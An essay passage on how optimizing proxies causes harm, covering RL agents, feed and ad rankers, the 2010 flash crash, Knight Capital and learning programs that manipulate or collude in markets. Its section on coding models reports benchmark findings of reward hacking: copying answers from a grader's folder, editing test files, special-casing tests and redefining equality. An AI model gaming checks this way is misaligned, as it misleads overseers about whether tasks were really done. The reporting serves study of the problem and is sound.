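The pandemic agent had only three actions: each day it could raise, lower or keep the current level of social distancing, out of five levels. Its proxy covered health and the economy but left out political cost, which the true reward included. With larger networks, the agent imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The true reward fell sharply because strict rules are unpopular when few people seem to be ill. Three actions were therefore enough for the proxy and the true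 reward to diverge, but many public health officials might prefer the larger network's policy, so the outcome was hardly a disaster.

Five of the nine proxies led to lower true reward as networks grew, and in four of those cases the change was sudden. The number of actions didn't predict which proxies would do this. Larger networks lowered the true reward for the pandemic agent, which had three actions, but not for the Atari agent, which had 18 actions and was tested with two proxies. Longer training on one of the Atari proxies did eventually lower the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same kind of decline once optimization passed a threshold in simulated environments with various numbers of states and actions.

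More recent experiments have used language models that write and run code. These models have far more options than an ad ranker, but the experiments are still useful because researchers can keep the options fixed while increasing the pressure. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the gap between success on the proxy and success on the real task grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models harder versions of the same tasks without adding new ways to cheat, and every model cheated more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both made by Anthropic, did not cheat on the standard tasks but had cheating rates of 1.8% and 1.2%, respectively, on the harder ones.

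More selection doesn't always have this effect. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) tested a method in which a second model picks the best of several candidate moves at each turn. A check of 2,300 successful attempts found 17 cases of cheating, including nine when the selector chose from four candidates and four when it chose from eight. Selection based on a model's judgment may have been less likely to reward tricks than direct training on a test score would be.

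### Taking actions away, and adding one

Thaman also tested what happens when the environment offers fewer chances to cheat. One agent, asked to search a large log file for certain records, originally found a folder intended for the scoring program and copied the answers from it. Once Thaman removed access to the folder, the agent did the work honestly. Across all the models and tasks, reducing access to files cut cheating by 36.9%. A combination of four measures, including stricter checks, cut cheating from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the task success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. This supports the skeptics' view that limiting access helps, though Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models find subtler ways to cheat.

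Removing a single kind of action is less reliable. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54% of the time on one set of tasks. Making the test files read-only worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them, but models could still cheat in other ways. They could write code that recognized a particular test and returned the answer it expected, or redefine what "equal" meant so that any answer passed. Hiding the tests completely brought cheating close to zero but also made the models worse at ordinary tasks.

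One of the most effective changes Zhong and colleagues made was to give the models an extra action, which let them stop and ask for human help when a task seemed to contain an error. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The launch-or-wait program has no such option. A third action, such as passing a doubtful alarm to a person, would broaden its range of actions and make it considerably safer.

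## What ad and feed rankers have done to attention and opinion

Platforms have used rankers on billions of people for well over a decade, so there is now field evidence as well as toy models. The evidence is much clearer on how rankers affect people's use of time than on how they affect beliefs, and it is most limited on events such as elections and massacres. An effect on one doesn't establish an effect on the next, since a feed can keep someone scrolling for an extra hour without changing their mind, and people who change their minds don't always change their votes.

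### Time and attention

A post's position in a feed strongly affects how many people respond to it. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, measured this on Reddit's main forum for US politics, where the code for the ranking formula was published. Two posts swap places when the lower one's score passes the other's. Because the two are almost equally popular at that point, a sudden jump in comments must come from the swap. Moving from second place to first raised the number of comments by 43.6%.

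Ranking also affects how long people stay. Around the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on large experiments with consenting users. In one, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced some participants' ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, which put the newest posts first, for three months. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Removing the ranking therefore cut their time by about a fifth (1.37/1.73 ≈ 0.79).

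Some of that fifth may reflect the flaws of a chronological feed. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* points out that such a feed puts no limit on people who post constantly, and that users like what they see less. A ranked feed may therefore draw more use partly because it sorts posts usefully.

Asking people about particular posts is a better test of whether the extra time is worth having. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, with 806 US users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker would have shown, which it chose by predicting engagement such as replies and time spent on a tweet. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked whether the person wanted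 to see tweets like these. Overall, people rated the ranker's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological list (about two thirds of answers usually fall within one standard deviation of the average). But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological list, so for politics, the ranker that did better on predicted engagement chose tweets that people wanted less.

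Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how this can happen even when a platform only wants its users to be happy. They compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who sees the bowl empty and refills it may make a guest's evening worse. In their model, a person's impulsive side continues to the next item whenever the current one is tempting enough, and their thoughtful side decides only when the impulsive side doesn't.

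Suppose a woman wants to watch ten videos on average, each worth twice as much to her as whatever else she would do with the time. If half of all videos tempt her straight into another, she watches 11, one more than she wanted. If nine in ten do, she watches 19 and barely benefits from opening the app, because the ten videos she wanted are worth 20 units to her and the session takes 19 units of time. If 19 in 20 do, she would watch 29 and end up worse off, so she deletes the app if she can foresee this. The platform would see her viewing time rise steadily and then drop to zero.

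That sudden drop gives people some protection, because a feed that wastes too much of their time eventually loses them. But it protects only those who foresee the problem and can leave, and only after the feed has taken away almost all the benefit they got from it.

### What happened when people lost their ranked feeds

The 2020 experiments changed people's feeds a great deal but barely changed their politics. Switching Facebook users to a chronological feed increased political content by 15.2% and content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, and reduced uncivil posts by 43%. After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people were on the issues, or in affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Another experiment removed reshared posts, which cut the political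 news in people's feeds by more than half. Participants ended up knowing less about the news, but were no more or less polarized.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the popular worry about echo chambers in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For three months, they cut the share of 23,377 users' Facebook feeds that came from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from 53.7% to 36.2%. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably. Only about one US user in five got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, so the echo chambers were also less complete than many people feared.

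These null results are good evidence against large, quick effects, but they leave more room than they seem to. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. An effect just under the limit would therefore equal more than five years of that growth. (The starting date also matters, since a trend that was already under way in the 1970s can't have begun with feeds.)

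The research team suggested several reasons for finding so little. Three months may be too short, people also get information elsewhere, and the platforms had already been around for many years, an explanation that turned out to be worth testing.

### Switching the ranker on

In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They paid US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so the researchers could compare the effects of switching the ranker on and switching it off.

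Switching the ranked feed off changed none of the political attitudes measured, much as on Facebook, but switching it on changed some of them. People who moved to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to hold a negative view of Ukraine's president. Across all the questions on policy and current events, their answers moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

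The difference probably comes from whom people follow. X's ranker showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organizations. Of those who switched to it, 11.7% followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who later switch the ranker off still follow those accounts and still receive their posts. If this explanation is right, the 2020 experiments came too late to detect the effect, because their participants had already chosen whom to follow while using a ranked feed.

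The explanation is plausible, but people who choose a chronological feed may differ from everyone else in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, and the difference remained. They also warn that the result comes from one platform at one time and may depend on the platform owner's preferences.

Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarization. The ranker moved opinions in one direction rather than pushing the two sides apart. The change seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, who were already more receptive.

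### Hostile posts

The evidence of polarization is stronger when researchers look only at hostile posts. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranker selected tweets with more hostility towards the other side (by 0.24 standard deviations) and more anger (by 0.47). Readers said those tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. But the researchers asked them right after each tweet, and the feeling may not last.

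Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) looked for a more lasting effect in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They built a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded, using a language model to find posts that expressed attitudes such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension pushed such posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. Of the 1,256 people who completed the study, about three quarters noticed no effect on their experience of X.

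People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the national trend. The estimates are rough, since the first could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, and people who saw more reported more, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

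Twitter's ranker favored hostile posts, and hostile posts cool people's feelings, yet Gauthier and colleagues found no cooling when they switched the ranker on. Much of the discrepancy is probably because Piccardi's extension made a far larger change than replacing one ordinary feed with another. It removed 91% of the hostile posts that people would otherwise have seen. It also ran during an election campaign, on people chosen because their feeds contained politics. Its results show how a ranker could change people's feelings if someone designed it to, which is close to what Hardt and colleagues mean by performative power. X's own ranker seems to use only a little of that power.

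### What political ads have done

Ad rankers have an even weaker record of changing minds. In the six weeks before the 2020 election, Allcott and colleagues replaced all political ads with other ads in the feeds of some of their 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week. Removing political ads had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, trust in the election, donations, turnout or opinions of the candidates. The study was large enough to rule out changes of more than 0.043 standard deviations in polarization and roughly 0.7 percentage points in turnout.

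One reason may be that the campaigns weren't trying very hard to persuade anyone. Most presidential ads went to people who already supported the candidate, and 46% of the ads asked for money, while 26% tried to persuade. Six weeks before an intensely covered election is also late to change voters' minds. Allcott and colleagues say ads may have more effect earlier in a campaign, or in countries where fewer voters have already made up their minds.

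A longer ad campaign may have had a small effect on who voted. *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'* re-examines an experiment on 2 million voters in five closely contested states, which tested eight months of social media ads for Joe Biden and against Donald Trump. Average turnout didn't change. Biden's supporters became 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote and Trump's became 0.3 points less likely, but the difference between the two effects is barely statistically significant.

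If that effect is real, a campaign that reached a million voters on each side would gain 4,000 votes and its opponent would lose 3,000. Biden won Arizona by 10,457 votes. An effect too small for anyone to notice in their own life could therefore help decide an almost tied election. But the harm (or benefit) would then come from a campaign that set out to change the result, and the ranker would only have delivered its ads.

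Clicks are also a poor guide to whether an ad has worked. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) describes three randomized trials of ads that urged people from under-registered groups to register to vote. The ads reached many people and got fairly high engagement, but had no detectable effect on registrations. A ranker that maximized engagement would still have ranked them highly. The result is reassuring for anyone who fears that whatever gets clicks must also control behavior.

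### A small shift in a billion people

The largest effect on opinion that Gauthier and colleagues found was only 0.12 standard deviations. To see what that could mean at scale, suppose that a billion people's views on some question follow a bell curve, and that a ranker moves them all by that amount in the same direction.

| Position on the original scale | People before | People after | Increase |
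|---|---|---|---|
| Above the old average | 500 million | 548 million | 10% |
| More than 2 standard deviations above it | 22.8 million | 30.1 million | 32% |
| More than 4 standard deviations above it | 32,000 | 52,000 | 65% |

Few people hold views far from the average, so even a small shift in opinion increases their number by a large proportion. Such a shift could matter a good deal for a movement that needs only a few thousand committed members, or for a referendum where the country is evenly split.

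But nobody in this example has changed much. All 48 million people who crossed the middle were already close to it, and the 20,000 new extremists were nearly as extreme before. The shift can change which side is larger when the two are nearly equal, but it can't turn a population of moderates into fanatics. The last row is also the least trustworthy, because real opinions may not follow a bell curve so far from the average, and even a survey answer four standard deviations out doesn't show how the person would act.

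Assuming that everyone's opinions move the same way also overstates the effect, because Gauthier and colleagues found little change among Democrats. The people whose opinions did change kept their party loyalty, so a change of opinion in 48 million people would not mean that as many changed their votes.

Multiplying the effect by time would also be a mistake. If a week of extra hostile posts cooled people's feelings by 2.5 degrees and each further week did the same, they would fall by about 130 degrees in a year, on a 100-degree scale. The effects must level off or fade, and the experiments haven't yet lasted long enough to show where.

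### What experiments on individuals can't detect

Like ordinary A/B tests, these experiments miss effects that reach both groups. People with different feeds still read the same newspapers and choose among the same politicians, so the comparison leaves out a ranker's effects on those newspapers and politicians.

Experiments that switch some users to a chronological feed can miss most of the rankers' effect. In a hypothetical country, 10% of political posts are hostile before platforms introduce rankers that reward hostility. Editors and candidates learn to write what the rankers reward, until 20% of all political posts are hostile. The rankers then select from these posts and show people feeds in which 22% are hostile. An experiment comparing these feeds with chronological ones would find a difference of two percentage points, although the rankers' full effect was 12.

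Milli and colleagues raise this problem about both their own study and the 2020 experiments. The ranker influenced even their chronological list, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them and those accounts may have learned to post what gets engagement. Rankers could also change social norms. If insulting one's opponents becomes normal online, people who have never seen a ranked feed may start to do it.

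Yet the experimenter would also find two points if the editors had become more hostile for another reason, such as competition from cable television or a bitter election, and the rankers had contributed only the final selection. The experiment can't distinguish a total effect of 12 points from a total effect of two. It would be wrong to conclude from the small measured part that rankers have had little effect on society, or to fill in the unmeasured part with prior beliefs about social media. The unmeasured effects could even reduce hostility, if some publishers gain readers by being calmer than their competitors.

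Getting people to leave a platform altogether is a stronger test. Gauthier and colleagues report that people who gave up Facebook in a 2018 experiment became less polarized. In a similar experiment in 2020, people who left reported votes that were somewhat less favorable to Trump, although the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. These tests are incomplete because they remove friends, groups and news along with the ranking, and they leave everyone else's feeds and the political system as they were.

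### Myanmar

The most serious accusation against any feed is that Facebook helped cause the mass killing of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. In August 2017, after a Rohingya armed group attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations. The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar, which the UN Human Rights Council set up, reported in 2018 that soldiers had carried out mass killings and rapes and burned villages. Around 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh. The mission thought an estimate of 10,000 deaths was conservative, and it wanted prosecutors to investigate the army's most senior generals for genocide.

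The mission described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It also called the company's response slow and ineffective. But it did not find that Facebook had caused the violence. It called for an independent examination of how far posts and messages had led to real-world harm, and regretted that Facebook couldn't provide figures on hate speech in Myanmar.

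Most of the known causes of the persecution were the actions of people and institutions. The army planned and carried out the operations. It also ran propaganda in secret. In 2024, another UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, traced a network of Facebook pages with anti-Rohingya posts to the military. Some of the pages looked like ordinary entertainment. Facebook had expanded in the country with few moderators who could read Burmese, and it admitted in 2018 that it hadn't done enough. The persecution also didn't depend on feeds. In 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar was online, violence in Rakhine State drove about 140,000 people from their homes, most of them Rohingya.

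The ranker's own contribution is harder to establish. A feed that favors posts with many reactions will tend to spread an inflammatory rumor further than a dull correction, and Amnesty International argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's algorithms spread hatred of the Rohingya in this way. Amnesty relied partly on internal documents in which Facebook's staff blamed recommendations and the pursuit of engagement for the spread of hate speech in general. The UN mission's findings don't separate people who saw hateful posts because of ranking from people who followed the pages or got the posts from friends. Some of the material spread without any ranking. In September 2017, chain messages warning Buddhists and Muslims that each was about to attack the other spread through Facebook's private messaging service, where users choose what to send and to whom.

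The small effects in American experiments are weak evidence that ranking had little effect in Myanmar. One reason the 2020 team gave for those small effects was that Americans have other sources of information, and many people in Myanmar had few. Ranking probably enlarged the audience for a campaign of hatred that the army and its allies had their own reasons to run, though nobody has measured by how much. If so, a system that could only order posts contributed to an atrocity without planning anything, because armed people who did have a plan were already using it.

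### Whether rankers have made people more predictable

None of these studies directly tests Russell's prediction that feeds make people more predictable. They measured what people saw, felt, believed and followed, but not how well a model could predict their next click.

X's ranked feed caused a lasting change in whom users follow, which probably affects what they click on later. But people follow a new account at least partly because they have discovered it, and Gauthier and colleagues can't separate that from a change in taste. Switching to the ranked feed also raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but a better choice of posts would explain that without any change in the users.

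In Moehring's model of Reddit users, a personalized ranker that maximized comments led people to engage with a less politically diverse set of publishers, and with publishers more like those they had engaged with before. People who usually commented on articles from unreliable publishers saw even more of those articles. The model holds each person's tastes fixed and changes only the order of the posts, so this narrowing comes entirely from giving people more of what they already respond to. Russell's argument is supposed to go beyond that ordinary explanation. Unlike the Reddit ranker, Pinterest's training for return visits widened people's interests a little.

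The link between extremism and clicks also looks weaker than Russell assumed. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw more hostile posts became colder towards the other party, but they didn't spend significantly more time on X or like and repost significantly more. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, although both kinds got more than non-political posts. A ranker could therefore learn to show a lot of politics for the immediate clicks, without first making anyone more extreme. However, the differences in likes and reposts mostly pointed in the direction Russell would expect, and a week is a short time to detect them.

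A platform could test Russell's prediction by randomly giving some users a ranker trained only on immediate clicks and others a ranker trained on months of engagement. After six months, it would show both groups the same randomly chosen posts and train a new model to predict each group's clicks. If Russell is right, the second group's clicks should be easier to predict, and a survey could check whether its members had also become more extreme. The random posts are essential because any ranker makes its users look predictable by showing them only what they are likely to click on.

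## What order-placing programs have done to markets

Exchanges record the price and time of every trade, and regulators can find out who made it, so the evidence on trading programs is more detailed than the evidence on feeds. Researchers have used this evidence to estimate how far one order moves a price, and investigators have used it to reconstruct two large failures almost second by second.

### How an order moves a price

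A fund that sells shares first uses up the offers to buy at the best price, then has to accept lower ones. Traders call the resulting change in price the order's impact. A large order usually reaches the market in small pieces, like the pension fund's million shares, and its impact depends mostly on its total size. For an order of Q shares, when V shares trade in a day and σ is the share's daily volatility (roughly the size of a typical day's price move), the average impact is about

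I ≈ Yσ√(Q/V),

where Y is a constant that people often take to be 1. With a volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume then moves the price by about 0.2%, and an order for 10% moves it by about 0.6%.

*Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) reports that this square-root rule holds approximately in several kinds of market, in the 1990s as well as in today's electronic trading, and whatever the trader's strategy. The constant Y is less certain. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reconstructs large orders from 178 days of anonymous trading in Apple shares and estimates Y at 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. With the lower figure, the order for 1% of volume would move the price by only 0.07%.

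Impact grows with the square root of order size, so an order four times as large has only twice the impact. This is mildly reassuring, because a program trying to push a price further has to trade much more for each extra step. But small orders have a large impact for their size. The first 1% of the day's volume moves the price 0.2%, and the next 9% adds only about 0.4%.

*The "double" square-root law* (2025) uses Tokyo Stock Exchange data to argue that trading itself moves the price, whether or not the trader has any information. The impact of each small piece of an order fades after the trade.

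*Co-impact* (2018) found that the rule works fairly well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of the day's volume, and less well outside that range.

### Money entering and leaving the stock market

Traders can offset a sell order in one company's shares by buying them and selling something similar, but it is harder to offset money leaving the stock market altogether. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2023) estimates that every $1 invested in the US stock market raises its total value by about $5. Gabaix and Koijen think this is because many funds must keep a fairly fixed share of their money in stocks, so few sell when prices rise.

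A simple example shows how that can produce a factor of five. Suppose one fund owns every share in the market, worth $80, along with $20 in bonds, and its rules require it to keep 80% of its money in stocks. An outsider buys $1 of shares from it. The fund now has $21 in bonds and cash, so its rules require $84 in stocks. It can't get more shares, because there aren't any, so the price rises until its remaining shares are worth $84. With the outsider's $1, the market is now worth $85, $5 more than before.

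Economists have traditionally expected a much smaller effect, because investors who notice that stocks have become too expensive should sell them. Marginal Revolution's *This piece is proving to have legs* (2021), a blog post about the work, raises the related worry that if flows of money push prices so far from their proper level, somebody should be earning excess returns by betting against them. Gabaix and Koijen can answer that the funds with enough money to do this mostly aren't allowed to. That is plausible, but the $5 figure also depends on a fairly new statistical method, which uses the unusual trades of large investors to separate the effect of flows from that of news.

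Even if the figure is right, order programs control little of this leverage. The fund decides whether to move money out of stocks, and the program only controls how the shares are sold. A program that sells one company's shares so that the fund can buy another's doesn't change the total amount invested. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), which relates the estimate to the impact of individual orders, notes that the square-root rule applies to orders that are neither too fast nor too slow, in normal trading conditions. Execution programs usually stay within those limits, but one went outside them in May 2010.

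### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The official account of the crash is a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report's main findings and test part of its account against the records of every trading account in the market where the crash began.

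Markets were already volatile that afternoon, partly because of bad news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. According to the official report, the company had taken more than five hours to complete an earlier sale of the same size, because it had used human traders and programs that did consider price and time.

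High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding large positions, bought many of the contracts at first. Other firms bought E-minis while selling the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. The high-frequency traders soon began to sell what they had bought, largely to one another. In the 14 seconds before trading stopped, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

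All of that trading counted as volume, so the selling program sped up. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute, which at 9% implies a total volume of about 30,000 a minute. To see how the feedback works, suppose that unrelated trading comes to 20,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, including the program's own sale. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, then in the next it sells

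0.09 × (20,000 + mS).

If nobody resells the contracts (m = 1), the program settles at selling about 2,000 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands five times, it settles at about 3,300. If each changes hands more than 11 times (1/0.09 ≈ 11.1), it never settles, and sells more every minute until the order is finished or no buyers are left.

By 2:45:28, the price had fallen more than 5% in less than five minutes. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. The next trades could have set off a cascade of "stop" orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a certain level. To prevent this, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-minis trade, paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place until the exchange had found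 a new starting price by auction. After the pause, the price steadied and then rose, although the program was still selling.

The shares of individual companies kept falling because many firms' systems had stopped automatically so that people could check what was happening. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level. The exchanges later canceled those trades. By 3:08, most prices were close to their earlier levels.

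### Who or what caused it

CME disputed the emphasis on the selling program. In a response quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said that the seller made up less than 5% of sales during the period in question. It also argued that futures had moderated the crash, because at the worst point the E-mini's price range was as little as 20% of that of the largest fund tracking the S&P 500. CME had an interest in making these arguments, since the sale took place on its exchange, but the square-root rule gives its objection some support. At 2% volatility, an order for a tenth of the day's volume should move the price by about 0.6%, so a fall of more than 5% needs some explanation besides the size of the sale.

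Kirilenko and colleagues found that over four days of trading, including the crash, the high-frequency traders and the more traditional market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, 8% of what the program was trying to sell, so they were never going to absorb the rest. The high-frequency traders also responded to price changes during the crash as they had on the three days before. Their programs therefore didn't have to malfunction, or even do anything unusual, to make matters worse.

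Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), suggest that the firms that normally keep prices in different markets aligned had stopped doing so. This left the seller with only the buyers in one market, when there may have been plenty of money elsewhere. They describe their evidence as suggestive. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the program never sold at the prices buyers were already offering and only waited for buyers to come to it. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders waited in this way and half did not. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged a British trader with manipulating the E-mini market and contributing to the crash.

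The disagreement is mostly about how much each cause contributed. Hardly anyone thinks the program would have caused a crash on a calm morning, but such a large and hurried sale probably made some difference.

### How far it was a proxy failure

The program's 9% target was a proxy for selling no faster than the market could absorb. This proxy is sensible on most days, because heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. On May 6, much of the trading came from programs passing the same contracts back and forth, so volume rose as buyers disappeared. The program's own sales helped cause this. It kept to its target but failed to get the decent price its owner presumably wanted.

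In that sense the crash was partly a proxy failure, and it shows how much a system can do with one kind of action. It is weaker evidence about optimization, because the program followed a fixed rule and didn't search for ways to score higher. A cleverer program with the same target would have sold at about the same rate, so the crash doesn't show that harm grows as optimizers improve. The seller also had good reason to choose a better target next time, since, as Menkveld and Yueshen note, such an event can be extremely costly for a large seller. A platform whose ranking system wastes people's time, by contrast, may earn more from it.

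The harm was large compared with an ordinary afternoon of trading, but it fell far short of a worldwide catastrophe, and most prices recovered within 36 minutes of the first sale.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on accidental trades by an order program that was not optimizing any measure.

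The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the accident to old code in Knight's router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the router. In 2005 it moved the function that counted how many shares Power Peg had already traded, and didn't test whether the feature still worked. In 2012 it installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch. A technician didn't copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation, so on that server the switch still turned on Power Peg.

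When the market opened, seven servers worked properly. The eighth started the old feature, which could no longer tell when an order was complete. From 212 customer orders, it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in some stocks and about $3.15 billion of bets against others. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10%. At 2% volatility, the square-root rule would give a move of about 1.4% even for an order of half a full day's volume, so this too was well outside normal conditions.

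Before the market opened, Knight's own systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. One part of the order system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information didn't reach the router. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the trading. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old feature on those as well.

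The router had no score to raise, so this was not a proxy failure, but the case still bears on the claim that narrowness limits harm. The router could only send orders, and the bug gave it no new kind of action. It was dangerous because it could act quickly, had direct access to the market, and had no working limit on its total trading. But most of the loss fell on Knight, and the wider market kept operating.

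### Programs that learn to manipulate

The flash crash program and Knight's router followed instructions that people had written, by design or by mistake, but a program that learns could find a harmful strategy that nobody intended.

*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020), by Takanobu Mizuta, describes a simulation in which a program had 800 opportunities to trade in an artificial market with 900 other traders. A genetic algorithm searched for the most profitable sequence of trades. After 15 million simulated markets, it arrived at a strategy that made money by amplifying price swings. Mizuta calls this market manipulation, although the program had no information about what manipulation was or that it was possible.

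Mizuta then repeated the search with one change. The program's trades no longer affected prices, as in backtesting, where a firm tests a strategy on past data. This time the program didn't discover manipulation, because it couldn't profit from trying to move prices.

Backtesting therefore hides the incentive to manipulate, much as myopic training hides a feed's incentive to change people. This protection isn't very dependable. A backtest that leaves out price impact makes large trades look more profitable than they are, so firms have a good commercial reason to include it. A program that keeps learning from live trades will encounter price impact anyway. However, a program can easily make 15 million attempts in a simulation but not in a real market, where it would lose money on most of them and other traders would adapt.

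### Programs that learn to collude

Several learning programs can also settle on a strategy that benefits all of them at everyone else's expense. In the best-known example, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) simulated competing sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a method that continually updates its estimate of the long-term profit from each action in each situation. The programs couldn't communicate, but they learned to charge more than competitive prices. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually raised them again, which made undercutting unprofitable.

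*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found something similar among simulated traders who have private information about what an asset is worth. These traders face a dilemma because each purchase raises the price and reveals some of their information.

Suppose a share is worth $12 more than its price, and each block of 1,000 shares that either of two programs buys raises the price by $1. Both programs have this information, and each has to choose how many blocks to buy.

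| What the programs do | Blocks bought | Rise in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 each | $8.00 | $16,000 each |
| Both hold back | 3 each | $6.00 | $18,000 each |
| One holds back, the other doesn't | 3 and 4.5 | $7.50 | $13,500 and $20,250 |

Both programs do better if they both hold back, but either could earn more in the short run by buying extra. When they hold back, people who trade against them lose, and so does anyone who relies on the price, because it reflects only $6 of the missing $12 instead of $8.

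Dou and colleagues identify two ways in which the programs come to hold back. The first is a price trigger, similar to the punishment in Calvano's simulations. A program responds to an unexpected price movement as if a rival had bought too much, and trades aggressively for a while. The second is closer to a shared mistake. When prices are noisy, an aggressive trade may do badly by chance, and the program may rarely try one again, so it never learns that such trades are profitable on average. If all the programs learn this way, they all become too cautious, and all profit from it. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, calls this outcome an "experience-based equilibrium".

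Myopic training should prevent the price trigger, since a program that counts only the current round earns the most by not cooperating with the others. It probably wouldn't prevent the shared mistake, which doesn't require the programs to look ahead.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" because it means having a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues deny that there is any "agreement, communication, or intent." This is a fair point about the law, because a regulator may find it hard to prosecute a conspiracy if nobody conspired. It matters less for the question of harm, because the traders on the other side pay the same amount whether or not there was an agreement.

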